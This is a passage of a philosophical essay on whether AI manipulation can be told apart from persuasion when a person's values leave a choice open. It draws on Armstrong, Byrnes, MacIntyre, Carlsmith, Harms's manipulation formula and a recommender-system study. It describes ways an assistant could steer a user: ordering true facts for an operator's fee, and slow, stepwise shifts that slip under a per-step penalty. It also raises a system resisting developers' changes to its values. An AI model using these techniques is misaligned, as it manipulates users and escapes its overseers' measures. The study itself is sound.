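Still, partial indeterminacy is not much protection. On the scores given earlier, staying wins by 5.5 to 5 at a weight of 0.5, but moving wins by 5.3 to 5.25 at 0.55. That small change is enough to make Dana leave the country, and it keeps her within *B*. An operator that wants its fee has no reason to push her to 0.9, so the test detects manipulation only when an operator pushes her further than it needs to.

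### Explaining and manipulating by the same means

Armstrong doubts that we could recognise the salesman by his methods. He imagines a system that is fully on our side and is explaining something important to us that it understands much better than we do. It will simplify by leaving out irrelevant details and some arguably relevant ones, stressing whatever helps us to follow, and playing down what would only confuse us. A clever manipulator would do the same. Requiring truthful statements doesn't separate the two cases, because a system can manipulate people using only true statements. It can even do so while telling the whole truth, by choosing the order in which it presents the facts, as the assistant does in variant 2.

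We also can't count on a friendly system having no reason to influence us. Almost any system that isn't indifferent to what people do has a reason to influence them, and a friendly one would at least aim for them to be happy, which is a goal about their mental states.

Armstrong concludes that explanation differs from manipulation only in its result, because an explanation leaves us with a better understanding of the situation. But understanding is difficult to measure, and if developers reward a system for producing it, they are training the system to aim at a particular state of mind, which sounds like what they wanted to prevent.

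One reader objected that a teacher would then be manipulating her students, and that teachers can measure understanding well enough. Armstrong replied that some religious groups do regard secular schooling as indoctrination, and that as people understand more, they tend to become more individualist and less attached to traditional practices. He likes these changes but can see why others don't, and he thinks we have to use some of our own values to tell teaching from indoctrination. The objection is stronger than he allows, because a child who has learned long division can do it whatever anyone thinks of individualism. But it applies less to Dana's question for the assistant, which was not much like long division.

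*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) reaches a similar view with a less abstract argument. It describes the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation as important in theory but "hard to sustain in practice", because many conversations contain both.

Another of Armstrong's readers argued that better understanding does not rule out manipulation. His example is a two-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler chooses between two slot machines without knowing their average payouts. Suppose she thinks machine A pays 1 on average and machine B pays 2. In fact A pays 1/2 and B pays 2/3. She overestimates both but ranks them correctly, so she plays B. Now someone shows her a long series of genuine results from B. She correctly lowers her estimate for B to about 2/3, still believes A pays 1, and switches to A. She knows more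 than before, but she now earns an average of 1/6 less per play. Armstrong's reader would call this manipulation if the person showing her the results did it on purpose.

That seems right, although a gambler who kept playing A would soon discover the mistake. But we need to know what the machines pay, as we do in this example, to say that she now chooses worse. Suppose that Dana is too optimistic about both moving and staying, and the assistant corrects her only about staying. She decides to move. On the true scores, moving is worse than staying by 0.5 if the weight on her career is 0.5, and better by 0.6 if the weight is 0.6. Both weights are admissible, so there is no fact about whether the selective truths left her with a worse choice. We might still object to the assistant's method, since it corrected only one of her errors.

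### Free will and approval

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI modelled on the human brain, thinks the ordinary concept of manipulation is confused. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes (2026) looks for what some alignment researchers call its "True Name", a definition exact enough to hold up when a highly capable system looks for loopholes. He currently guesses that manipulation has no such definition, or at least none that would help.

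Byrnes traces the concept of manipulation to the way we explain one another's behaviour. When we watch someone reach for her coffee, we can't predict each movement, but we can predict that she will drink it. We say that she wants the coffee, and we picture the wanting as something that starts in her, with no earlier cause. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, we trace the action back past you to Bob, whose will seems to have started it. On Byrnes's account, this is what we mean when we say that Bob manipulated you.

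But wants do have earlier causes. An empty stomach, for example, releases a hormone that makes a person want food. On this picture, the better someone can predict what Dana will want, the less sense it makes to ask whether a decision came from her or from what happened to her. Byrnes expects a very capable AI system to understand people as things that respond predictably to their circumstances, and he doubts that a desire not to manipulate them would then constrain it.

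His reasoning resembles an older argument about free will. Philosophers often imagine what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls global manipulation, in which someone reprograms most of a person's mind by brain surgery or supernatural means. Most people think the victim is not free. Some philosophers then argue that a universe where earlier events determine everything is relevantly similar, so nobody in it is free. If having outside causes were enough for manipulation, everything would manipulate everyone, which is the second half of the collapse argument's conclusion.

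The obvious reply is that some causes differ from others in ways that matter. Even if every want has a cause, it can still be true that you would not have pressed Bob's button if you had known what it did. A reader of Byrnes's post made a similar point by describing manipulation without mentioning the will. In his description, one party tells another, who has some preferences, falsehoods or half-truths that predictably mislead her, and she acts on them in a way that serves the first party. Byrnes answered that the concept can rest on ideas about free will even if particular examples never mention it. The reader is more convincing about lies, but his description assumes she already has preferences, so it covers variant 1 and gives little help with the other two.

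Byrnes also goes through definitions and methods that other researchers have proposed, and most of them fail on changes of value:

- Abram Demski suggests that we recognise an agent when we can predict its results but not the steps it will take. Someone whom an AI system had brainwashed into wanting paperclips, and who pursued them cleverly, would still be an agent in this sense.
- Developers could train a system to avoid large effects on the world, since changing people's goals usually has large effects. But telling them an important truth can have equally large ones.
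- Game theory can explain why we hold people responsible for what they do, but it usually takes their ultimate goals as given.

He is also dissatisfied with comparing people to how they would have been if the AI had done nothing, and with building an AI that does not care what they end up wanting.

Byrnes also claims that "counsel" and "manipulation" often differ only in whether the speaker approves. People who become good at changing what others want tend to call it inspiration or leadership, and they buy books with titles like *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, which don't mention manipulation. He worries that an AI system could likewise slowly shift a society's norms towards its own goals while classifying everything it said as helpful advice.

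Some experimental evidence supports this. In *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017) asked American adults and working policymakers about nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them, for example by setting a default option. People judged nudging in general to be more ethical when the examples suited their politics, but this difference disappeared when the descriptions contained no partisan cues. In a passage quoted by the Harvard Kennedy School, the researchers add that people also find nudges more "manipulative" when they oppose the policy or the policymaker. They conclude that people confuse their attitude to a method with their attitude to its purpose, which is possible only if the two attitudes are distinct.

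In ordinary speech, people can also call an act manipulative and still approve of it. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, discuss an example from the philosopher Allen Wood, in which a politician silences a heckler by skilful manipulation instead of having security remove him, and we might well applaud. Wood also points out that people explain what is wrong with social media by saying that it is manipulative. This would explain very little if the word just meant "influence of a bad kind".

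These examples are evidence against the view that manipulation is merely influence we dislike, but they give less reason to reject it in Dana's case. Suppose her parents say the assistant in variant 3 manipulated her, and her new employer says it gave her good advice. Both know that everything it told her was true and that it had nothing to gain. They may disagree only about whether she should have gone.

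### Concepts without definitions

Many people have failed to define manipulation, but this is only weak evidence that nobody can. One of Armstrong's readers thought it plausible that a definition exists, but also that it might be too complicated to grasp, or that the word might cover several conflicting notions. We can't tell which of these is true from the failure of simple definitions. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) found no consensus definition, and organised the possible ones by incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Only harm obviously depends on what is good for the target, so the other three might still apply even if her values are indeterminate.

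Manipulation may also be a good concept without a definition. Jongepier and Klenk report that Marcia Baron found the cases "too varied" to have a common core, and that Michael Kligman and Charles Culver called the search for a definition a "fruitless endeavour". They think there are core cases, such as Othello's, but leave open whether these share anything that all manipulation must have. They borrow William Alston's term "combinatorial vagueness" for words whose use depends on several conditions, with no sharp line between the combinations that are enough and those that aren't. "Species" also resists definition, yet biologists use the word all the time. Jongepier and Klenk also quote Sophie Grace Chappell's comparison with mountains. Nobody can say exactly what makes something a mountain, and mountains shade into hills, but geologists still study them.

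If manipulation is like this, premise 1 is too strict, because moving someone away from a baseline would be only one of several typical features of manipulation. Armstrong does not say that the word is useless either. He thinks that no boundary separates explanation from manipulation, but that explanation does differ from extreme manipulation, so developers could at least forbid some practices. He adds that an AI system would need to manipulate people less if its values were closer to theirs.

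This helps with the collapse argument only if the target's values are indeterminate in some of the clear cases. Othello's case doesn't qualify, because his jealousy was simply a mistake. Moving Dana to 0.9 when *B* runs from 0.4 to 0.6 is a better example, because it is clearly a distortion even though the edges of *B* are blurred. If *B* ran from 0 to 1, distance from her values would supply no clear cases, and any clear cases would have to come from some other feature of the influence. Byrnes also has a reason to want more than clear cases. People can usually manage with a vague rule, but a capable system with its own goals might put a great deal of effort into working within the vague part.

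### Manipulation inside a single mind

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, answered Byrnes by arguing that a precise concept of non-manipulation probably exists, even though nobody has found it. He suggests that a general intelligence solves hard problems by breaking them into smaller ones and giving each to a different part of itself. A part working on one subgoal could often do better by taking over another part to work on the same subgoal. If the parts did this all the time, the system would never finish anything complicated. So any general intelligence built this way must have some rule that stops its parts from manipulating one another. Wentworth expects that different minds would arrive at much the same rule, and that humans may already follow it without being able to describe it. He admits the argument is frustrating because it gives no hint of what the rule is.

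The earlier post *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* describes the kind of planning he has in mind. Someone who decides to hang paintings in her apartment can work out later how to attach them, because she expects to do so without changing the rest of her plan.

Byrnes doubts that human minds have separate parts in this sense. Suppose you want to look nice tonight, and your wool sweater is wet. A very hot dryer would dry it in time but shrink it. You don't stop caring how you look just to get the sweater dry. Byrnes thinks this is because looking nice stays at the back of your mind while you think about the sweater, much as you stay aware of a whole painting while looking at one corner. The reply was that people do get caught up in subgoals and forget what they were for. Byrnes agreed, but said that they later notice the failure and learn from it.

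Another reader pointed out that the puzzle remains even if the mind does one thing at a time. If you need to buy food, you might set a reminder to influence your future self. You would not consider making yourself vomit so that you would be hungrier later and buy more. So people seem to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable ways of influencing themselves, and it would be useful to know how.

Even if Wentworth is right, it is unclear whether the rule would apply to Dana. The part of a mind that dries the sweater has a definite job. That job is the baseline, and another part interferes by making it do something else. Byrnes makes a related point against Jacob Cannell's proposal, which he reads as suggesting that an AI could learn what manipulation is from its own case and apply the idea to people. An AI that wants only paperclips has a simple reason to protect its goal, because there would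 be fewer paperclips if it stopped wanting them. Unlike that AI, Dana is trying to find out what she wants, and nobody has given her a ranking of her career and her parents for the assistant to leave alone.

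## Does denying moral facts erase the line between persuading and manipulating?

Long before anyone could ask an AI assistant for advice, philosophers worried that manipulation might not be distinguishable from persuasion. Their worry was about the absence of moral truth, rather than the absence of a fact about what one person values. If nothing is good or bad apart from how people feel about it, then someone arguing about right and wrong has no moral truth to show his listener. He can only try to make her feel as he does, which sounds a lot like manipulation.

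### Emotivism

The worry arose over emotivism, a kind of anti-realism about value which holds that moral judgements express feelings or attitudes and do not state facts. *MacIntyre and the Emotivists* (Mahon, 2013) traces the theory to a dispute with a realist, G. E. Moore, who argued in 1903 that goodness is a real property that we know by intuition and can neither define nor detect with the senses. Twenty years later, C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards replied that "good", as Moore used the word, stands for nothing. They said it shows the speaker's attitude and may stir up the same attitude in others.

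C. D. Broad illustrated emotivism in 1934 without endorsing it. Saying that an act is good, he suggested, might be like describing it and adding "Hurrah!", or like describing it in a pleasant tone with a smile. A. J. Ayer then made the theory famous, and C. L. Stevenson worked it out in the most detail.

Suppose Dana's brother tells her it would be wrong to move so far from their parents. On Stevenson's analysis, he means roughly that he disapproves of her moving and that she should disapprove too. His remark is partly a way to change her attitude, as a frown would be. If all moral talk works like this, it is hard to say how Dana's brother differs from Irving, who made Tonya feel guilty about doing Y.

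### MacIntyre's argument

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre argued that emotivism does away with "any genuine distinction between manipulative and non-manipulative social relations". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre*, he considered emotivism false because he believed reason can determine the best life for human beings. But he also believed most modern people live as though it were true.

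He starts from Kant's contrast between treating people as ends and treating them as means. Dana's brother treats her as an end if he offers her what he takes to be good reasons for staying and leaves her to judge them. He treats her as a means if he says whatever is likely to keep her at home. We can reconstruct the rest of the argument in four steps:

1. An influence on someone's values is non-manipulative only if it offers her good reasons and leaves her to judge them.
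2. A reason is good only if it meets a standard that does not depend on anyone's preferences.
3. If emotivism is true, no such standard exists for questions of value.
4. So if emotivism is true, every influence on someone's values is manipulative.

The first step is close to accounts that define manipulation as interference with a person's reasons, and the third is roughly the emotivist view. The argument depends mainly on the second step, which is doubtful. Suppose Dana's brother points out that there are no direct flights home in winter. This is a good reason for her to hesitate because she wants to see her parents. It might not be a reason for someone who didn't.

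MacIntyre would answer that Dana then has no reason for wanting to see her parents, only an arbitrary preference. In a passage quoted in Olszynka (2016), *Some Problems of Alasdair MacIntyre's 'Emotivism Thesis'*, he argues that if I have no compelling reasons to offer my opponents, I can't have relied on any in making up my own mind. But a reason can count for me even if it wouldn't convince everyone. Dana's brother may have many reasons that support his view by his own standards, even if a stranger could dismiss them.

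The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that under emotivism, people who cannot persuade one another with reasons will each use the others for selfish ends, and even those who dislike living this way will have to manipulate others to avoid being manipulated. It compares this with Hobbes's picture of life without a government. But selfishness does not follow from emotivism, since wanting Dana to be happy and disliking guilt trips are attitudes too.

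MacIntyre also claims that people can manipulate others without knowing it, because they may believe they are appealing to an impersonal standard when they are really expressing their feelings "in a manipulative way". On Noggle's early account, a sincere person like this would not be a manipulator. Olszynka instead argues that unintended manipulation must at least succeed, since an unintended attempt that changes nobody's mind is hardly an attempt. Yet MacIntyre's main evidence that moral debate has stopped being rational is that the two sides just repeat themselves and nobody gives way. MacIntyre does say that people who protest mostly sway those who already agree with them, and he could offer this as a reply. It would allow for some unintended manipulation, but much less than his conclusion requires.

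His best historical example also raises a doubt. The economist John Maynard Keynes belonged to a circle of Moore's admirers who thought they were using intuition to settle what was good. Keynes later recalled that whoever sounded most certain won. Mahon repeats Keynes's description of Moore's gasps of incredulity, Lytton Strachey's grim silences and Lowes Dickinson's shrugs. MacIntyre concludes that emotivism accurately describes how these people used moral language, even if it is wrong about what moral language means. But they all believed in moral facts and still browbeat one another. Keynes could also distinguish winning an argument with a gasp from winning it with a good point without relying on Moore's indefinable property of goodness.

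### What emotivists can say

In *Ethics and Language* (1944), Stevenson had already distinguished rational from non-rational ways of changing people's attitudes. He calls a method rational if it works by changing what someone believes about the facts. Dana's brother uses a rational method if he tells her that their father's eyesight is failing. He uses a non-rational one if he says "abandon" instead of "leave", or lets his voice break. Stevenson calls the most important non-rational methods persuasive, because they rely on the emotional force of words and on the speaker's tone and gestures.

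This distinction is real and requires no moral facts. An observer with no opinion about whether Dana should move could still work out whether her brother had changed her beliefs or only her mood. But it differs from the distinction between manipulation and honest influence. In Stevenson's scheme, any factual claim that a speaker expects to change someone's attitude can serve as a reason, so the assistant in variant 2 is using a rational method when it picks and arranges true facts to earn its operator a fee. The indifferent assistant in variant 3 is also using a rational method. A speaker who vividly describes a famine to people who feel too little about it is using a non-rational method, but few people would call him a manipulator.

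Stevenson also held that the choice of method is itself an ethical question. If he is right, someone who says we ought to prefer rational methods is expressing an attitude, and the emotivist seems to have replaced the line between persuasion and manipulation with approval of persuasion.

Persuasion and manipulation are different methods whatever anyone thinks of them, just as kicking a dog differs from stroking it. Emotivism denies only that moral facts make one worse than the other. MacIntyre says emotivism obliterates any "genuine" distinction between the two, which suggests he thinks a genuine distinction needs moral facts. By that standard, emotivism also obliterates the distinction between cruelty and kindness, so the problem isn't specific to manipulation.

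Approving of a method is also different from approving of its result. If Dana's brother wants her to stay at home but condemns guilt trips even when one would keep her there, he is judging the method as well as the outcome. Still, an emotivist has many factual differences to choose from, such as whether the speaker lied, hid his motives or played on fear. Which of these she calls manipulation depends on the emotivist's own attitudes, and someone with other attitudes may draw the line elsewhere.

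Bruce Waller replied to MacIntyre in *The Virtues of Contemporary Emotivism* (1986). According to Paz (2022), in *Alasdair MacIntyre e o Emotivismo Moral*, Waller defends a later version of emotivism, taken from Rudolf Carnap and Herbert Feigl, that separates basic judgements of value, such as "dishonesty is bad", from particular ones, such as "lying is bad". On this view, people cannot settle disagreements about basic values by reasoning, although they can recommend a value as a way of promoting some goal. They can reason about particular judgements by checking the relevant facts and asking whether the judgements follow from a basic value they share. Waller argues that most moral discussion takes place within a framework of shared basic values. Emotivists can therefore distinguish arguments that appeal to those values from attempts to bypass them. He adds that an appeal to emotion is not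 always manipulative.

Waller's reply works well for ordinary disagreements. If Dana and her brother both think that children should be nearby when their parents need help, they can argue about whether their parents need help now. Dana may be wrong about this, and her brother may correct or mislead her. But a shared framework doesn't settle every disagreement. They may agree that work and family both matter and still disagree about how many missed Sunday lunches a career is worth. Waller's theory then leaves them with two attitudes and no way to reason from one to the other. His remark about emotion is also right, but it doesn't help us identify which emotional appeals are manipulative.

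Paz also discusses Nicholas Unwin's *Can Emotivism Sustain a Social Ethics?* (1990), which defends emotivism as a reasonable view for a plural society. One attraction is that people who disagree about how to live may still agree on how to argue. Dana's parents and her new employer want different things from her, but both could accept a rule against lying to her about the salary. The rule would need only their agreement to support it. They would find it harder to agree on a rule about which true facts an adviser should mention first.

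John Lemos defends MacIntyre against recent emotivists in *The Problems with Emotivism* (2000), and points out that MacIntyre meant his attack to cover other subjectivist theories, including existentialism. If so, emotivists can't avoid his objection simply by adopting a more refined kind of anti-realism.

Allan Gibbard's refinement is the most relevant because he asks which kinds of pressure are legitimate in a conversation. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), he holds that to call something rational is to express acceptance of norms that permit it. A confident assertion puts pressure on listeners to agree, which Gibbard calls a conversational demand. A speaker who makes such a demand without any claim to authority is browbeating people. Gibbard contrasts this with Socratic influence, in which the speaker asks questions and the listener reaches a conclusion by her own standards.

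Moore's gasps were conversational demands, while a friend who asks Dana how she felt the last time she lived abroad is exerting Socratic influence. This distinction improves on Stevenson's because it depends on whether Dana reaches her view through her own judgement, not merely on whether her beliefs change. Gibbard would still say that calling an influence "legitimate" expresses acceptance of certain norms for conversation. But a speaker who accepts those norms has to apply them to himself, so he can use them to recognize that he has browbeaten someone into the right answer.

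Socratic influence is less reassuring when the listener's standards don't settle the decision. The assistant in variant 2 could use only questions, first asking Dana what she would do on free weekends abroad, and asking who would drive her father to hospital only after she had started to picture the flat. Dana would answer each question by her own standards, but the order of the questions could still determine her decision.

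### Lewis's conditioners

C. S. Lewis believed in an objective morality, which he called the Tao. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he made the broader charge that people who reject it can no longer educate their children, only condition them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about advanced AI, discusses this argument at length in an essay from his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*.

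One of Lewis's examples is a Roman father who teaches his son that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. If the father believes this, he is passing on a value that he thinks binds him too, and Lewis compares him to an old bird teaching a young one to fly. If he believes only that it would be useful for his son to think so, he is more like a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about. Lewis imagines a future generation with enough scientific knowledge to choose the values of everyone after it. Since these "conditioners" would no longer believe in the Tao, they would have only their own impulses to guide them.

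Lewis's two fathers may say the same words to their sons. They differ in what they believe, so Lewis's test resembles Noggle's early account and has the same awkward result. By this test, a sincere fanatic educates his children, while an anti-realist who teaches his daughter to share her toys conditions her.

Carlsmith objects that Lewis never says what anyone should do if there is no Tao. Frightening consequences would not show that anti-realism is false. And if Lewis is right about those consequences, then without a Tao, ordinary parents, teachers and friends would also be manipulating people when they change what others value, though on a smaller scale than the conditioners.

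Carlsmith grants that anti-realists have a problem here. If two people disagree about what ultimately matters, it is not obvious how one could convince the other except by altering her mind to suit himself. The safest policy would be only to help people see what follows from values they already have. Carlsmith thinks this breaks down with young children. A parent deciding whether to teach a child generosity might ask whether the child is, at heart, a follower of Ayn Rand who would despise generosity on reflection. There may be no answer, because the child's values are not yet settled. Carlsmith thinks adults are partly like this too, and that we shape one another whenever we argue, make art or fall in love.

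Carlsmith does not conclude that all of this is tyranny. He says he has no systematic account of acceptable influence, but he thinks anti-realists can keep many of the norms people already use. It matters whether someone agreed to an interaction that might change her values, understood what it involved, and was free to leave. The method of influence also matters. Carlsmith is happy for people to offer him thought experiments to try to change his moral views, but he would not want them to use gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's internal settings step by step until its outputs improve.

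He also argues that belief in moral facts makes little difference to these norms. Even if there were one true set of values, that would not entitle anyone to brainwash everybody into accepting it. As he puts it, "Christians need not endorse inquisitions". This seems to be the best reply to Lewis. If we would object to a method even when it led people to the moral truth, our objection can't depend on there being no moral truth.

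The argument also applies to the people who build AI systems, since they deliberately shape those systems' goals. Some of them compare this to creating a new person with good values, rather than changing the values of someone who already exists. Carlsmith replies that current training repeatedly alters an existing system. At some point during training, the system might have its own values and not want its developers to change them. If such a system mattered morally, its developers would have to ask whether they were brainwashing it.

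Not all of Carlsmith's norms help with a child, who cannot consent to her upbringing and does not understand what it will do to her. They are more useful for Dana. If she doesn't know about the fee in variant 2, she doesn't fully understand what kind of conversation she is having, and we can say so without deciding what she values or what is valuable.

### Reasons that depend on a standpoint

MacIntyre assumed that a good reason must meet a standard independent of anyone's preferences. Under two well-known theories, a good reason need not meet such a standard, but reasons still don't reduce to whatever a person wants at the moment.

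Sharon Street defends one of them, Humean constructivism, in *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008) and later papers. On this view, a fact is a reason for someone to act if the judgement that it is a reason survives scrutiny from the standpoint of their other judgements about reasons. People can be mistaken about their own reasons, even though nobody else has to agree with them, because their judgements have consequences they may not have noticed. Street calls the view Humean because she doubts that merely being an agent commits anyone to particular values. She accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula who valued torture above everything else would have reason to torture people.

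Bernard Williams reached a similar position in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). He argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her from the motivations she already has to a motivation to do it. He counted her loyalties, projects and emotional habits among her existing motivations, along with her desires. In his view, sound deliberation also corrects her factual mistakes. In his example, a man who wants a gin and tonic mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. He has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, however much he wants to.

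Williams's other main example is Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James. Owen's family insists that he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. If no sound deliberation could lead him from what he cares about to enlisting, on Williams's view the family's claim is either false or a misleading way of saying something else. They might truthfully say that they would be proud of him. So a theory without impersonal reasons can still criticise how people use moral language to pressure one another.

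When a person's standpoint settles a question, both theories supply the baseline that MacIntyre thought anti-realists would lack. Dana's brother would not leave their parents for any salary. If the assistant talked him into leaving by playing on his envy of a colleague, it would move him away from what he had reason to do, judged by everything else he cares about. The same is true of Dana when her fixed points decide the matter, as they would if the job abroad were only a little better for her career.

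When the job is much better, no such answer follows from her standpoint. Her other judgements leave open whether Dana has most reason to stay, so on Street's view that claim neither survives nor fails scrutiny from them. Williams's account is even less help with the choice. It covers when someone has *a* reason to do something, and Dana has reasons on both sides. It provides no way to weigh them unless her motivations do.

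Williams points out a further indeterminacy in the idea of deliberation. Besides working out the means to an end, deliberating can involve imagining what a life would be like, which can create a new desire or destroy an old one. He says no fixed boundary separates rational thought from inspiration and conversion, so it is sometimes indeterminate what a person has reason to do. He does not consider this a defect in his theory, because he thinks our talk about reasons really is vague in this way.

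This problem is independent of Dana's lack of a ranking. Suppose the assistant gets her to imagine her first morning in the new city, and she finds that she wants it badly. She may have discovered a reason through sound deliberation, or she may have undergone something closer to a conversion and acquired a desire that her earlier motivations did not support. Williams allows that there may be no fact about which happened. If there is no such fact, and manipulation requires bypassing sound deliberation, then there is no definite answer to whether the assistant manipulated her.

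Williams later suggested that blame can sometimes give people reasons they did not have before. Someone may have no motivation to keep a particular promise but still want the respect of people he respects, and because he wants it, their blame can lead him to care about the promise. Dana's brother might change her in this way by being disappointed in her. It would be odd to call all such disappointment manipulative, since much of moral education depends on it, but it does more than inform her of a reason she already had.

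### What anti-realism contributes

The collapse argument works only if a person's own values leave a choice open. Anti-realism does not show that such people exist, since someone can have a definite ranking even if there are no moral facts. Realism does not guarantee a baseline either. Even if some things are objectively worth caring about, the facts might not determine whether a good career outweighs living near one's parents. The table shows what an influence on the choice could lead each person away from.

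| | Dana's brother, who has a settled ranking | Dana, when her values leave the choice open |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about value settle the choice | the facts, and his own ranking | the facts |
| Facts about value exist but leave it open | his own ranking | nothing |
| There are no facts about value | his own ranking | nothing |

So anti-realism makes a difference only for people like Dana, and only if realism would have settled the matter for them. It rules out the one standard that could have replaced her missing ranking. This gives some support to the premise that her own values are the only possible baseline, but it doesn't make anyone's values less settled.

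Even if moral facts exist, they might not be the right replacement. If Dana really ought to move, the assistant in variant 2 led her towards the right choice, so by that baseline it did not manipulate her. But anyone who objected to the way it arranged the facts for a fee would probably still object after learning that she ought to move.

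## Can the baseline be what the person would have wanted otherwise?

Dana's values leave her choice open before she talks to the assistant, but they might settle it in other circumstances. If she had never asked the assistant, she would presumably have decided anyway, since the company abroad won't wait forever. If she could think about the move with full information and unlimited time, she might reach an answer. Either result could serve as a baseline.

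### If the AI had done nothing

Goodin's "putative will", what the target would have decided without the influence, is an early version of the no-influence baseline. Max Harms, who works on AI systems that let people correct them, turned the idea into a formula in *Formal Faux Corrigibility* (2024; discussed in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*). Harms admitted that he couldn't define the difference between manipulating someone and counselling her, so he penalised both as a stopgap.

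His formula compares two policies, where a policy is everything the system would do in each situation. One is the system's actual policy, and the other is the "null policy" of doing nothing. Each gives a probability distribution over the values the person might end up with. Let *sim* be the similarity of the two distributions, which is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they come apart. Then

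manipulation = (1 + loss of power) / *sim* − 1,

where loss of power is how much less the person's actions can shape the world to suit her values, and is 0 if she has gained power. An idle system scores 0. A system that costs her no power but lowers the similarity to 0.5 scores 1.

The formula does not distinguish changes for the better from changes for the worse. Harms conceded that it would discourage a system even from "talking about the history of philosophy". Byrnes thought this understated the problem, because plain facts can also change what a person wants.

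Harms replied that he meant terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake, and not plans. The system may tell someone that a shop is closed, which changes his plan to go there. It should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering, unless the stories only offset some other pressure on him. Harms also described driving home toward a small town, learning that an accident had closed the road, and taking a detour. The news changed his route but not how he judged outcomes. Byrnes then noted in his post that his objection might be overstated, though he still had no idea how to give the kind of AI he studies such an abstract goal.

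The distinction works well for closed shops. Applying it to Dana requires a weighting she lacks. Suppose the assistant truthfully tells her that flights home are cheap, which raises the closeness score of moving from 2 to 3. Moving is now better if the weight on her career is above 0.5, whereas before the weight had to be above about 0.545. If her weight was 0.52 all along, the news changed only her plan. If it was 0.45, the news was not enough to make moving the better option, so her firm wish to move means that the conversation changed her values too. Both weights are admissible, so there is no fact about which of these happened.

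"Doing nothing" is also hard to define. Harms points out that people would probably switch off an idle AI and build another. If the replacement would have changed their values, the first AI has an incentive to make the same changes. It also can't protect people from anyone who would have manipulated them in its absence, because their values would then differ from what they would have been without it.

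Harms suggests a narrower comparison, with what the person would value if the AI froze only for the present moment. This would let the AI protect her, but it would barely penalize slow influence. One similarity score he mentions is e^(−*D*), where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Suppose the distribution over Dana's weight is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the assistant shifts it by 0.1. Then *D* is 0.5. If an operator has the assistant make the same shift in a hundred equal steps over several weeks, and we compare each step with the moment before, the hundred values of *D* add up to only 0.005.

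Harms has since disowned his wider formula, because a system that maximised it could have reason to make the world terrible by most people's standards. But the error was in how he measured power, so it isn't an objection to comparing people with how they would otherwise have been.

### "Natural" changes in preference

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products a website shows each user. A system trained to keep people engaged over the long run can succeed by learning what they like or by getting them to like whatever is easiest to supply. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed estimating before deployment how a system would change users' preferences, and penalising it for changes that stray from a baseline.

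In the model, a user's preferences at time *t* are a list of numbers, *u*ₜ, and each item is a list of numbers, *x*. The item's value to her is the product *u*ₜ · *x*, which is high when the two lists match. At each step the system shows her a selection of items and she picks one, usually one she values highly. What she has seen may then change her preferences.

Nobody can observe *u*ₜ, so the researchers train a neural network to estimate the user's next preferences from past selections and choices. An assumed rule about how people choose turns this estimate into a prediction of what she will pick, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the data. To simulate the user with a new recommender, the researchers show the network that recommender's selections, sample a choice, add it to the history and repeat.

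Carroll and colleagues use two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences, which they call a very crude proposal. The other is how her preferences would have shifted "naturally", ideally if she knew about all the available content and had full control over the process. Since nobody can collect data on such a user, they substitute a recommender that makes random selections. They then score each item she picks three times, using the preferences she has at that moment, the ones she started with, and the ones she would have had with the random recommender. A system that gets people to love what it shows them does well on the first score but badly on the other two if they would otherwise have disliked that content.

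The test used simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. These users tended to adopt preferences they expected the system to satisfy. Their choices were also more predictable in some parts of the circle, which gave the system an incentive to push their preferences there. The table shows average scores over 1,000 simulated histories; the totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.

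| System | Current preferences | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Looks one step ahead, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term system steered users into one region of the circle and got the most engagement. What they picked there had slightly negative value by their initial or natural preferences. The penalty kept users much closer to both baselines but reduced engagement by about 30 percent.

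The penalised systems were trained to maximise exactly this sum, so their higher totals show that the training worked, not that the users escaped manipulation. Carroll and colleagues also say they designed the simulation so that a long-term system would act on its incentive to shift preferences.

A more informative test was whether the neural network could replace the true simulated users. When the researchers trained and scored systems with the network alone, it estimated the unpenalised long-term system's total at 7.17, compared with a true total of 3.36, but still ranked the penalised system well ahead. So the method can apparently work without direct access to preferences, at least if each user has exact preferences to estimate, which the researchers list as a limitation. If Dana were a user, the network would spread its probability over several values of *u*ₜ, as though one of them were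 right.

Carroll's later paper with other colleagues, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, criticises using a person's initial state as the baseline. People change without anyone manipulating them, and a news recommender that keeps them informed changes them for the better. The paper treats natural shifts as a way to estimate harm, and harm is only one of its four ingredients of manipulation.

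It also reports that Farquhar and colleagues use the baseline differently. Designers first list the "delicate" parts of a person's state, such as her moods and beliefs, and specify how these would naturally develop. They then train the system as though those parts would develop that way whatever it did, so it gains nothing by steering them. The system may still change them by accident. This approach comes closer to the difference between variants 2 and 3 of Dana's conversation, because it concerns what the system has reason to do rather than how much she changes.

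### Why should the uninfluenced path count?

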